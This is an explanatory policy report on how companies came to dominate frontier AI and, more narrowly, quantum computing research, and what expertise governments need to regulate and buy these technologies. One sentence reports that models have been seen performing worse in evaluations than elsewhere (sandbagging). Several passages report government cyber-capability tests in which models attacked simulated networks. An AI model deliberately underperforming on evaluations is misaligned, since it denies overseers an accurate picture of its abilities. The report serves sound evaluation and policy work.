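# Private-sector dominance of frontier AI and quantum research, and the capacity government needs as regulator and customer

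## What are frontier AI and quantum technology, and what roles does government have in them?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones. These models handle many kinds of task, from writing software to answering legal questions. Quantum technology means devices that compute, measure or communicate by controlling single atoms, electrons or particles of light. Companies and a few universities now build most of the leading AI systems and much of the leading quantum hardware. Governments have to regulate, buy and agree rules for both technologies, often while knowing less about them than the firms they deal with.

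### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a program in which layers of simple processing units pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, or weight, and a large model has billions or trillions of weights. An algorithm sets these weights during training. The model produces an output for an example, and the algorithm scores that output and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the score.

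*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, describes the main steps in building an AI model. Developers first gather and clean data, much of it from the internet. They then pre-train the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model usually learns at this stage by predicting the next word of a text. Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge, which post-training shapes for use. In post-training, developers show the model worked examples from a particular field. They also reward answers that people prefer and, in mathematics and programming, answers that a computer can check. Finally, they connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, a web browser or a filter that blocks harmful requests.

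All of this takes compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, a rate that would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. Compute also matters after training, because many recent models work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, and they do better on hard problems when they have more processing power for those steps.

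A developer can keep a finished model for its own staff, sell access while keeping the weights on company servers, or publish the weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot recall them.

### Why abilities have to be measured after training

A developer cannot tell what a new model can do from its design alone. The model is trained to predict the next word, which only partly matches the developer's goal of giving accurate help. What it learns is also spread across so many weights that researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output, as Bengio and colleagues explain. Developers therefore have to give the model tasks and score the results, which is called pre-deployment testing when done before release.

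Earlier models are a limited guide to what newer ones can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tracks how well models carry out cyberattacks unaided. It measures the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how many hours the task would take a human expert. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models then exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, reaching the limit of what the test could measure. A later version did better still, and in 3 of 10 attempts completed an attack on a simulated network that no model had beaten before.

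The institute then spent five months building a harder simulated company network, Zero Energy. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two OpenAI models broke in that year. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every run they completed, with their cyber safeguards disabled, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

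Scores like these are more likely to understate than overstate what models can do. UK AISI limits how much text a model may process per task in its time-horizon tests so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this limit makes the results understate the models' abilities. Researchers have also seen models perform worse in evaluations than they do elsewhere, which is known as sandbagging.

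### Qubits, errors and error correction

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, whose state is a combination of the two values, called a superposition and written a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. Measuring a qubit destroys the superposition and gives 0 with probability |a|² or 1 with probability |b|². Several qubits can also be entangled, meaning that they share a single state. A full description of that state needs one number, called an amplitude, for every combination of 0s and 1s, so two qubits need four amplitudes, three need eight, and n need 2ⁿ.

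In *Quantum Computing Explained*, an introduction from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Google researcher Stephen Jordan explains that the measurement at the end of a quantum computation extracts only a small amount of information, so it is misleading to say that the machine tries every answer at once. A useful quantum algorithm makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up. Researchers know how to arrange this for only some problems.

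Qubits are also fragile. A stray magnetic field, a change in temperature or a cosmic ray can ruin a superposition. In March 2025 NIST described the best machines as having hundreds of qubits and making roughly one error per thousand operations, against about one in a quintillion (10¹⁸) for an ordinary computer. At one error per thousand, a calculation of 1,000 operations has a 37% chance of finishing without an error, and one of 10,000 operations has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. The calculations that would justify a large quantum computer need many millions of operations.

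Quantum computers can use error correction to compensate for unreliable qubits. An ordinary computer can store a bit three times and take a majority vote. If each copy flips with probability p, the vote is wrong only when at least two copies flip, which has probability 3p² − 2p³, or about three in a million when p is one in a thousand. Quantum engineers cannot use this method directly, because an unknown quantum state cannot be copied and measuring a qubit disturbs it. Instead, they spread the information of one "logical" qubit over many physical qubits and measure only relations between them, such as whether two neighbours match. The pattern of mismatches shows where an error probably happened without revealing the stored information. Adding physical qubits makes the logical qubit more reliable only if their error rate is already below a certain threshold, so the number of physical qubits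 is a poor guide to what a machine can compute. A quantum computer that corrects its own errors well enough to run long calculations is called fault-tolerant.

Developers are pursuing several kinds of quantum hardware. Trapped ions hold a superposition longer than superconducting circuits do, but compute more slowly. Other developers use neutral atoms, silicon or light. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was actively evaluating 15 companies in October 2026 and notes that the obstacles differ between technologies and between companies.

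Besides computing, quantum technology includes sensing and communication, neither of which requires a fault-tolerant quantum computer. Quantum sensors use the fragility of quantum states. Magnetic fields and changes in gravity disturb atoms, so a sensor can measure them through the disturbance. Atomic clocks are the oldest example of quantum sensors. Quantum communication sends quantum states, usually carried by light, from one place to another. Its best-known use is quantum key distribution, in which two parties create a shared secret key and can detect an eavesdropper because the eavesdropper's measurements alter the quantum states.

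### Why a large quantum computer threatens encryption

Public-key encryption lets people who have never met exchange secrets. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a second key that unlocks it. In RSA, a widely used system, the public key contains a number N that is the product of two large primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. N is commonly 2,048 bits (617 digits) long, and no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find the primes of such a number in a practical time.

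In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers. It turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can start with the number 7. Dividing 7, 7², 7³ and 7⁴ by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, after which the sequence repeats, so its period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 7² = 49. Of the numbers on either side, 48 shares the prime factor 3 with 15, and 50 shares the prime factor 5. For a 617-digit number, finding the period is the hard part. A quantum computer can hold a vast range of powers in superposition and make their amplitudes interfere, so that the final measurement gives information about the period.

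A cryptographically relevant quantum computer is one that could break the public-key encryption now in common use. None is publicly known to exist. Rutgers' *Part 1*, a set of university notes on public-key cryptography, puts the requirement for breaking 2,048-bit RSA at hundreds of thousands to a few million very high-quality physical qubits. Most industry experts expect such a machine eventually, possibly as soon as the 2030s, according to *Quantum Computing* (2026) from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Estimates of the date vary widely, partly because nobody is sure how many qubits are needed or how fast the number available will grow.

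Encrypted data is at risk even before a quantum computer can break the encryption, because an adversary can copy the data today and decrypt it later. This matters for any record that must stay secret for decades. The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and is designed to resist quantum attack. NIST already has such algorithms, but GAO found that none of 24 large US agencies had fully carried out the preparations for switching.

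### Regulator, customer and partner

As a regulator, government sets conditions on what companies may build, sell or export. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable (Transformer, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) attributes the decision to national security concerns about the models' cyber capabilities. Such decisions depend on knowing what a model can do, how much harm could follow and whether the company's own evidence is sound. The regulator also has to base its rules on something measurable. Some existing rules apply above a set amount of training compute, but Bengio and colleagues point out that this works less well once developers can improve a model by using more compute when it runs.

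An informed regulator can obtain, interpret and check technical evidence about what it regulates. Car safety is a familiar example, which the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) compares with AI. The US road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside, analyses and publishes the data, and sets national standards.

Government is also a customer for finished products and research. DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative pays companies to set out designs for a utility-scale quantum computer, one whose computation is worth more than it costs. The agency then checks whether a company can build the machine as designed and operate it as intended. When experts outside the developer do such checks, engineers call them independent verification and validation. DARPA thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed by 2033.

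Before paying, a buyer needs to know how well a product performs the buyer's own tasks and whether something cheaper would work as well. Scientists have sometimes shown that ordinary computers could match a celebrated result from a quantum machine. Standard tests of AI products can also miss faults. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, language models adjusted to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores barely differed from those of more reliable models. An informed customer can specify what it needs, test what it is offered and judge what it receives without relying on the seller.

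Government's remaining role is as a partner in setting norms, working with companies or other governments on standards and practices that no law yet requires. In May 2026 the US government's AI testing centre signed voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to examine their models before public release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). As a partner, government has to know which commitments are technically feasible, which an outsider could check, and what each side gains from them.

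Information asymmetry and a lack of absorptive capacity can cause problems in any of these roles. Information asymmetry exists when one party knows more than the other about what matters to their dealings. An AI developer, for instance, knows better than a government agency what data it used and which safety problems arose during development. Absorptive capacity is the ability to understand and use outside knowledge, which depends on already having related expertise. Disclosure can reduce an asymmetry, but it does little for an agency that lacks the expertise to use the information. Even if a company discloses all its qubits' error rates, an official needs some knowledge of physics to tell whether they fall below the threshold for error correction.

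### The public bodies

| Body | What it is |
|---|---|
| NIST | The US Commerce Department's institute for measurement, testing and technical standards |
| CAISSI | The AI testing centre inside NIST, which evaluates models for national security risks |
| UK AISI | A research body in the UK science department that tests frontier models before and after release |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission office that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act |
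| DARPA | The US Defense Department agency that funds high-risk research |
| NSA | The US signals intelligence agency, which also sets encryption requirements for national security systems |

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. The new name follows President Trump's order of 29 September 2026, which the Commerce Department says replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. According to Transformer, CAISSI and UK AISI can test models and advise, but neither has direct regulatory powers.

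## Who produces the leading advances in AI and quantum computing?

Companies produced 87 (91.6%) of the 95 AI models that the research group Epoch AI lists as notable for 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, attributes one of the other eight to academia, five to collaborations between companies and universities, and two to other organisations. The leading producers were OpenAI with 19 models, Google with 12, Alibaba with 11, Anthropic with seven and xAI with five. Industry's share was 60% in 2023 and nearly 90% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). Nobody has published an equally good count for quantum computing, where universities still produce or share in many of the best results.

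Universities helped develop more AI models than the one listed as academic. The 2026 report credits Tsinghua University with four models and the University of Illinois with three, and most of these must have been joint projects.

### How Epoch AI chooses its models

Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users or clear historical significance, or if it was the best model of its time at some task, usually on a recognised benchmark. A model also qualifies if its training compute cost reaches $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. Staff may add other models that they consider equally notable. They find candidates through news coverage, benchmarks, literature reviews and the announcements of leading laboratories. They aim to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent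 ones can take months.

These rules favour companies in recent years. Stanford HAI used a snapshot from 12 February 2026, when few papers from 2025 would have had time to collect 5,000 citations. A company could qualify immediately by spending enough on training, whereas a university team would usually have had to beat the state of the art. Late additions may therefore raise the academic total for 2025, but they are unlikely to close much of the gap, since companies lead by 87 to 1. Companies also trained the models that used the most compute.

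The count has other limits:

- Each model counts once, however capable it is, so OpenAI's 19 models and Google's 12 do not show which company had the better technology.
- Epoch AI requires reliable documentation that a model exists. A model that a company keeps to itself and never describes cannot appear, although it may belong to the frontier.
- Research that does not yield a notable model is missing. Epoch AI gives the example of a paper on how performance scales in board games, which it leaves out because the models were small and the work did not attempt a state-of-the-art result. It also excludes purely theoretical work.
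- Coverage is best for language and vision models and probably worse for specialised fields such as audio generation.

The total is thus good evidence about who builds large, prominent AI systems, and much weaker evidence about who has the ideas behind them.

### Publications and citations

Universities produce most published AI research. Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, using a database of English-language work. Where the authors' affiliations were known, academia produced 68.1% of them, government institutions 12.4%, industry 11.5% and non-profit organisations 4.6%. These figures give routine and important papers equal weight, so they measure activity more than leadership.

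The 100 most-cited papers of each year are a more selective measure, and academia produced the largest share of them in every year from 2021 to 2024. Papers written by industry alone fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Stanford HAI counts papers that companies wrote jointly with universities in a separate category. Including joint papers, Google contributed to seven of the top 100 in 2024 and Microsoft to five.

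Citations measure only published work. Companies have been disclosing less about their most capable models, so the fall from 19 papers to six could partly reflect greater secrecy. Papers from 2024 have also had less time to gather citations, so the ranking may still change.

### Quantum results from companies, universities and joint teams

No good count by sector exists for quantum computing. *Awesome Quantum Computing Experiments* (Le Régent, 2025) presents a database of experiments going back to 1998. The database lists each experiment's title, year, hardware type and performance, but does not classify the teams as corporate or academic.

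Patents are the nearest substitute for a direct measure of who produces the leading advances in quantum computing. *Mapping the global quantum ecosystem* (2025), a study by the European Patent Office and the OECD, covers inventions for which applicants sought international protection. Companies now account for about 80% of these inventions across quantum technology. In error correction, start-ups filed 39% between 2005 and 2024, other companies 43%, and universities and other public research organisations 16%.

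The result depends heavily on which patents are included. The *Quantum Index Report 2025* from MIT, as summarised by MIT Sloan, attributes only 54% of quantum patents to corporations and 37% to universities. One likely reason for the difference is that many Chinese applicants file only at home, so an international count omits their patents. Patents also show what an organisation chose to protect, and a university can make an important advance without patenting it, so the experiments are better evidence of who leads.

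Physicists grade quantum error-correcting codes by their distance. A code of distance d can correct any (d − 1)/2 errors that occur together, so codes of distance 3, 5 and 7 correct one, two and three errors. If p is the physical error rate and p_th the threshold, the logical error rate is roughly proportional to (p/p_th) raised to the power (d + 1)/2. Below the threshold, each increase of two in the distance therefore divides the logical error rate by about p_th/p. This ratio is useful for comparing machines because one with a higher ratio needs fewer physical qubits to reach a given reliability.

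**Companies.** In 2024 Google demonstrated this behaviour with a surface code, a widely used design that suits qubits laid out on a flat grid. An industry report treated the experiment as a key moment for the field, according to The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Report Says Error Correction Now The Industry’s Defining Challenge* (2025). However, *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) notes that the experiment tested memory, without logical operations, and that Google's team worked out the errors in its main distance-7 result after the run.

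In a paper written entirely by its employees, Quantinuum has since reported a much lower error rate on Helios, its trapped-ion machine. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of codes of distance 3, 5 and 7, which used 13, 37 and 73 qubits. These produced about 550, 38 and 5 logical errors per million rounds of error checking, a roughly twelvefold improvement at each step. The last figure is based on three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 rounds each, and the team's margin of error extends from about 3 to 9 per million. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* gives 772 per million for Google's Willow chip in comparable tests.

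Lavasani and colleagues also ran Clifford operations between two logical qubits, with about seven errors per 100,000 operations at distance 5. Clifford operations alone are not enough to run every quantum algorithm.

Other companies have reported advances in different parts of the problem. IonQ announced in October 2025 that it had performed operations on two physical qubits with 99.99% fidelity, or about one error in 10,000 operations. Atom Computing, which uses neutral atoms, showed that its logical error rate falls as it adds physical qubits. *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (2026) describes Atom Computing as the second company, after Google, to run error correction over many successive rounds.

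**Universities.** Physicists at Harvard and MIT led one of the broadest demonstrations of quantum computing so far, published in November 2025. Their system of up to 448 atoms combined the main elements of a fault-tolerant computer. *What quantum computer to buy?* (2026), a review for prospective buyers, reports that the system performed 2.14 times below the threshold in a four-round test. Quantinuum's later result is well ahead by this measure, but the Harvard team aimed to make all the elements work together. In the Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025), Mikhail Lukin, one of the team's leaders, called the experiments "by several measures the most advanced" on any quantum platform.

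Caltech holds the record for scale, with an array of 6,100 atoms. In Le Régent's data, the largest superconducting system has 127 qubits and the largest trapped-ion system has 100. The record is for size alone, although Le Régent counts only systems in which researchers can read out individual sites and manipulate the atoms' internal states.

In China, the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) has followed Google closely. Geo News' *China challenges Google in quantum error correction with Zuchongzhi 3.2 processor* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the university's Zuchongzhi 3.2 processor achieved an error rate that fell as the code distance increased to 7. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor*, then moved from memory to computation. On a 107-qubit chip, they carried out all the logical gates needed to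 build any Clifford operation, without discarding failed runs. The gates are still poor. The one that links two logical qubits had an average fidelity of 64%, although the measurement method caused some of that loss. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *A superconducting surface-code processor with lattice-surgery logical operations*, worked on the same problem at Zhejiang University.

In July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced a joint computation on 70 logical qubits. It used 2,415 operations between pairs of logical qubits and 468 non-Clifford T gates. IBM (2026) reports that the logical error rates were a tenth of the physical ones and that the task took 15 minutes, while leading methods on ordinary computers would take an infeasibly long time. The team chose the task because it is hard to simulate and possible to verify, so the result is not yet a practical application.

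Microsoft and Atom Computing jointly entangled 24 logical qubits in November 2024, using Microsoft's software and Atom Computing's hardware. This was a record at the time, according to Live Science's *New quantum computing milestone smashes entanglement world record*.

Classifying results by sector involves some judgement. The Harvard team works with QuEra, a start-up that came out of Harvard and MIT laboratories, and with NIST and the University of Maryland's Joint Quantum Institute. One could reasonably classify the team's 448-atom system as academic or as joint, so any future count by sector would need a rule for such cases.

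### The United States, China and Europe

Countries' rankings depend on the measure. The table combines figures from the AI Index and *Benchmarking quantum technology performance*, a study by the Brussels think tank ECIPE. In the last column, ECIPE's figures are for Germany, the highest-ranked European country.

| Measure | United States | China | Europe | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 2 | Stanford HAI |
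| Share of AI publications, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% | 11.1% | Stanford HAI |
| Share of top-cited quantum computing papers | 34% | 16% | 4% (Germany) | ECIPE |
| Share of top-cited quantum communication papers | 17% | 34% | 7% (Germany) | ECIPE |
| Share of top-cited quantum sensing papers | 23.7% | 23.3% | 8% (Germany) | ECIPE |

The publication shares are rough because the database listed no country for 39% of the papers. The US leads by more in the number of AI models than in their quality. The best American model was only 2.7% ahead of its Chinese competitors in March 2026, according to *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026).

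Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China. Lynch warns that this comparison probably understates Chinese spending because the Chinese government also invests through "guidance funds", which seek financial returns while serving state priorities. These funds deployed an estimated $912 billion across all industries, including AI, between 2000 and 2023. A Chinese developer with such backing belongs in the AI Index's industry category, but calling it private without qualification would be misleading.

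State and company research are just as hard to separate in Chinese quantum computing. Lin and colleagues' paper has more than two dozen authors from QuantumCTek, a company in Hefei, alongside others from USTC, Hefei National Laboratory, Tsinghua University and several other institutes. American teams also combine companies with universities and public laboratories, but Quantinuum's result shows that an American company can reach the front of the field with its own staff.

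Europe has many quantum companies but comparatively little capital. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) identified more than 440 quantum companies worldwide, 32% of them in the EU. According to the EPO and OECD, the United States has only around 30% of the start-ups, but firms based there received about 60% of all recorded investment in specialist quantum companies. American buyers can also acquire European expertise. In 2025 IonQ bought the British company Oxford Ionics for $1.1 billion, one of several deals in McKinsey's *Quantum Technology Monitor 2026* (2026). The US share of international quantum patents has nevertheless fallen, from 41% in 2015–2019 to 31% in 2020–2024, while Europe's has grown.

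### How far "private dominance" holds

"Private-sector dominance" is accurate for frontier AI in the sense that companies train and control nearly all the leading models. Correcting Epoch AI's bias against recent academic work might lower the industry share by a few percentage points, while including undisclosed models would probably raise it. "Corporate dominance" would be more precise, because some Chinese firms have state funding. Neither term fits AI research as a whole, since university researchers write most of the papers, including the most-cited ones.

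Companies also lead in quantum computing, but by a much narrower margin than in AI. They hold most of the international patents and have achieved the lowest of the logical error rates described above. About two dozen manufacturers now sell more than 40 quantum processors, according to MIT Sloan, and all the candidates in DARPA's evaluation are companies. But universities led the 448-atom and 6,100-atom experiments, and in China a state university is at the front of the field. Government scientists can also still take part in the research, as NIST's collaboration with the Harvard team shows.

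The public share of investment in quantum start-ups fell from a third in 2024 to 3% in 2025, McKinsey found. But start-up investment is only part of the field's funding. Governments added $12.7 billion to their quantum commitments in 2025, while venture capital firms invested $4.9 billion, according to SRI's *A banner year for quantum*. The two sums are not directly comparable, because government commitments can cover several years. Still, they show that governments fund a large part of quantum research, even as companies take over more of the hardware.

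## Why did this research move into companies?

Frontier AI research moved into companies mainly because training a leading model came to cost more than research grants could cover, while companies could hope to earn the money back from products. Quantum computing research has moved only partly into companies. Those companies earn little so far, and publicly funded physicists can still build machines that rival theirs.

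### Rising training costs

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition model that began the current boom in neural networks, in less than a week on two gaming graphics cards. Developers then found that larger models trained on more data kept performing better, and the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

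*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of this growth to larger machines. Between 2019 and 2025, the number of chips in the leading systems grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, and so did the performance of each chip. Training runs became about 1.4 times longer each year. Multiplied together, these increases come to about 3.6 times a year.

Better chips make each calculation cheaper, but the number of calculations has grown faster than the cost of each has fallen. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of training frontier models grows by a factor of 2.4 each year, while the International AI Safety Report gives a more recent figure of 3.5. At the lower rate, training becomes ten times as expensive in a little over two and a half years, and at the higher rate in less than two.

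These estimates include the cost of hardware only for the part of its working life that a training run uses, but someone still has to buy the whole cluster. The hardware for xAI's Colossus, the largest known AI supercomputer in March 2025, cost an estimated $7 billion. A university can rent chips instead, but at an assumed $2 per chip per hour, renting 10,000 chips for 90 days would cost $43 million, not counting preliminary or failed runs. According to Pilz and colleagues, renting more than a few thousand chips can be too expensive for academics even for short periods.

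### Ownership of compute

Companies owned less than 40% of the computing power of the world's AI supercomputers in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. Pilz and colleagues obtained these figures from public information on about 500 systems. Those systems make up only 10–20% of world capacity, but the shift is too large for the sample to explain it. Companies' true share is probably higher, because they disclose less about their machines than governments do.

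Public computing capacity also grew quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, and that of private clusters by a factor of 2.7. Over six years, those rates would multiply public capacity by 34 and private capacity by nearly 390.

| Date | Largest known AI supercomputer | Owner | AI chips | Estimated hardware cost (2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
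| June 2019 | Summit | US Energy Department | 28,000 | $200 million |
| June 2023 | Frontier | US Energy Department | 38,000 | $600 million |
| June 2024 | GenAI 2024a | Meta | 25,000 | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 200,000 | $7 billion |

In June 2023 the US government still owned the largest known supercomputer, yet OpenAI had already released GPT-4, so hardware alone cannot explain the companies' early lead. The Energy Department built its Summit and Frontier supercomputers for many branches of science, and researchers compete for time on them, but a company can use most of a cluster for one model for months.

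Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They rent some of it to AI developers and other customers, including universities and governments. A public body can therefore use advanced chips without owning them, but it then depends on a supplier that may also be developing frontier models.

A public cluster that stays the same size quickly becomes a smaller share of world AI compute. According to Stanford HAI, the world total has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022 and reached the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Suppose a government owned 1% of that, or 171,000 H100s. After three more years at the same rate, the world total would be 3.3³, or about 36, times larger, and the government's share would be 0.03%. If the government expanded its cluster 1.8 times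 a year, the historical public rate, its share would still fall to 0.16%. To keep its 1%, it would need about 6.1 million H100s. The world total may well grow more slowly, since power supply and chip production both limit it, but even at half the rate a one-off purchase would lose most of its share.

### Pay and the movement of researchers

Companies can offer researchers higher pay and larger computers. In 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. Few people receive such offers, but no university or government pay scale comes near them. Access to computers also attracts researchers, because those who want to study how the largest models learn usually have to work where the models are trained.

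In *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, published in *Science* in 2023, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. They also found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. They warned that AI tools developed in the public interest might become scarce as companies came to control the computing power, data and talent.

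Their finding about large models still holds, but more new PhDs in the United States and Canada are entering academia. Their number rose from 79 in 2022 to 145 in 2024, while the number entering industry rose only from 280 to 288. Among those who went into academia, industry or government, industry's share fell from 77% to 65%. Stanford HAI concludes that this challenges the idea of an academic "brain drain".

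The survey covers only new graduates, so it does not show how many established professors left for companies, and the trend spans only two years. Industry still recruits twice as many new PhDs as academia. Even so, universities gained researchers while producing almost none of the notable models of 2025, which suggests that a shortage of people is not their main obstacle to training such models.

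### Products that pay for the next model

A company can use a successful model to raise money for a larger one. Pilz and colleagues trace this cycle to the early 2020s, when OpenAI's GPT-3 and GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant, showed that large language models had commercial uses. Investors then financed more chips, developers used them to train better models, and those models attracted more users and investment. Serving those users requires many computing clusters, whereas a government research programme usually needs only a few.

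The cycle can continue without profit because investors can pay for expansion before revenue covers it. According to Epoch AI, revenue and outside funding have enabled OpenAI and Anthropic to increase their compute faster than the world total has grown. Epoch AI put capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026. A public laboratory has no comparable source of growth. It may win a larger grant if its model succeeds, but it does not collect a fee each time someone uses the result.

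Research groups with less money can sometimes substitute better methods for compute. The non-profit institute Ai2 trained Olmo 3.1 Think, a model with about 32 billion weights, on carefully selected data. According to Stanford HAI, its results on several benchmarks are comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many weights. Grok 4 still scored higher on a difficult school mathematics competition, with 93% to Olmo 3's 78% in Stanford HAI's chart. Companies can also apply such methods at a larger scale.

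### The longer history of research funding

American business overtook the federal government as a funder of research and development (R&D) in 1980, long before the AI boom. In 1964 the government paid for 67% of US R&D and business paid for 31%. By 2022 the government paid for 18% and business for 75%, according to *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025) from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the US agency that measures research spending.

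After inflation, federal R&D funding nearly doubled between 1964 and 2024, but the economy grew faster. As a share of GDP, federal funding fell from 1.86% to 0.63% while business funding rose from 0.86% to 2.54%, as NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026) shows.

Companies already did much of the research when the government was paying for it. According to NCSES, they carried out 57% of federally funded R&D in 1964 and 19% in 2024, while universities' share rose from 8% to 31%. Paying for the work gave officials more influence over industrial research, because an agency could specify what it wanted from a contractor and examine what it received. A company that develops a model with its own money doesn't have to follow an agency's specifications or submit the model for examination.

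Total R&D figures exaggerate how far the government has withdrawn from funding science, because two-thirds of the spending goes to developing products and processes rather than to research. Business funded only half of basic and applied research in 2022 (NCSES, *Business Sector Funded Half of U.S. Research Performance in 2022*, 2025). The federal government was still the largest funder of basic research in 2024, with a 40% share compared with 34% for business. In 2000 the shares were 58% and 19% (National Science Board, *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026*, 2026).

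US businesses spent $65 billion on AI R&D in 2023, a third of what the federal government committed to R&D across all fields the following year.

### Does "private" research rest on public investment?

Critics of the term "private research" point out that companies built on work that taxpayers funded, and much of the history supports them. Geoffrey Hinton, who led the AlexNet team, had studied neural networks for decades with the help of public grants. The team trained its model on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that academics had assembled. Google bought the team's start-up in 2013. Governments also paid to educate many of the researchers whom companies later hired.

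Companies have since contributed fundamental ideas of their own. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Patent data cannot show how much credit universities and companies each deserve for advances in AI. In US patents issued in 2024, 29% of citations to scientific articles referred to work by American academics and only 7% to work by American businesses, according to the National Science Board. But biology and health accounted for 57% of the cited academic articles, so the figures reflect medicine more than AI.

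Public funding did help produce the ideas, as the objection says, and that strengthens the case for continuing it. But for a regulator or buyer, who controls the results now matters more than where the ideas came from. A grant that helped produce a published method 20 years ago gives a government no right to inspect a model that uses the method today.

### Why quantum computing differs

Quantum companies are closer to their public origins than AI companies are. In 1995, physicists at NIST used a trapped ion to demonstrate a quantum logic gate, one of the basic operations of a quantum computer. One of them, Christopher Monroe, later moved to the University of Maryland and in 2015 co-founded IonQ with Jungsang Kim of Duke University. Google started its hardware programme in 2014 by hiring John Martinis and his group from the University of California, Santa Barbara. Oxford Ionics and QuEra also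 grew out of university laboratories.

Quantum computing companies lack the revenue that drives expansion in AI. IonQ, one of the best known, had sales of $43 million in 2024 and a net loss of $332 million. Customers cannot yet do enough valuable work on a quantum computer to pay for the next machine, so companies depend on investors, parent firms and governments, which are also important customers. In 2024, the Australian and Queensland governments committed A$940 million to PsiQuantum, a Californian developer, through shares, grants and loans.

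Governments also still fund the physics behind quantum computing. According to the National Science Board, the US National Quantum Initiative Act of 2018 created a coordination office in the White House and authorised new research centres under the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Energy Department. Many open problems still involve controlling a few hundred or a few thousand qubits, so a well-equipped university group can work on them without a company's budget.

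Quantum research may rely more on private money as the machines grow. A fault-tolerant computer will need far more qubits, along with specialised factories, cooling and control electronics. PsiQuantum raised $1 billion from investors in 2025 to build machines on that scale. If quantum computers begin to earn revenue, their developers could enter the same cycle of revenue and investment as AI companies, and governments would have less influence as funders.

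### Attempts to rebuild public capacity

The United States, Britain and the European Union are all adding public computing power for AI research. The largest planned systems would be substantial even by company standards, but most existing ones are much smaller.

| System | Position | AI chips | Approximate share of world AI compute at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | Opened in 2025 | 5,448 | 0.03% |
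| JUPITER, Jülich | Opened in 2025 | About 24,000 | 0.14% |
| Solstice, Argonne National Laboratory | Announced in 2025 | 100,000 | 1.4% |
| Colossus, xAI, for comparison | As of March 2025 | 200,000 | 1.2% |

These shares are based on counting each chip in the European systems and Colossus as one H100, and each of Solstice's newer chips as about 2.4 H100s. Solstice's share will be smaller by the time the full machine is running, because the world total is still growing.

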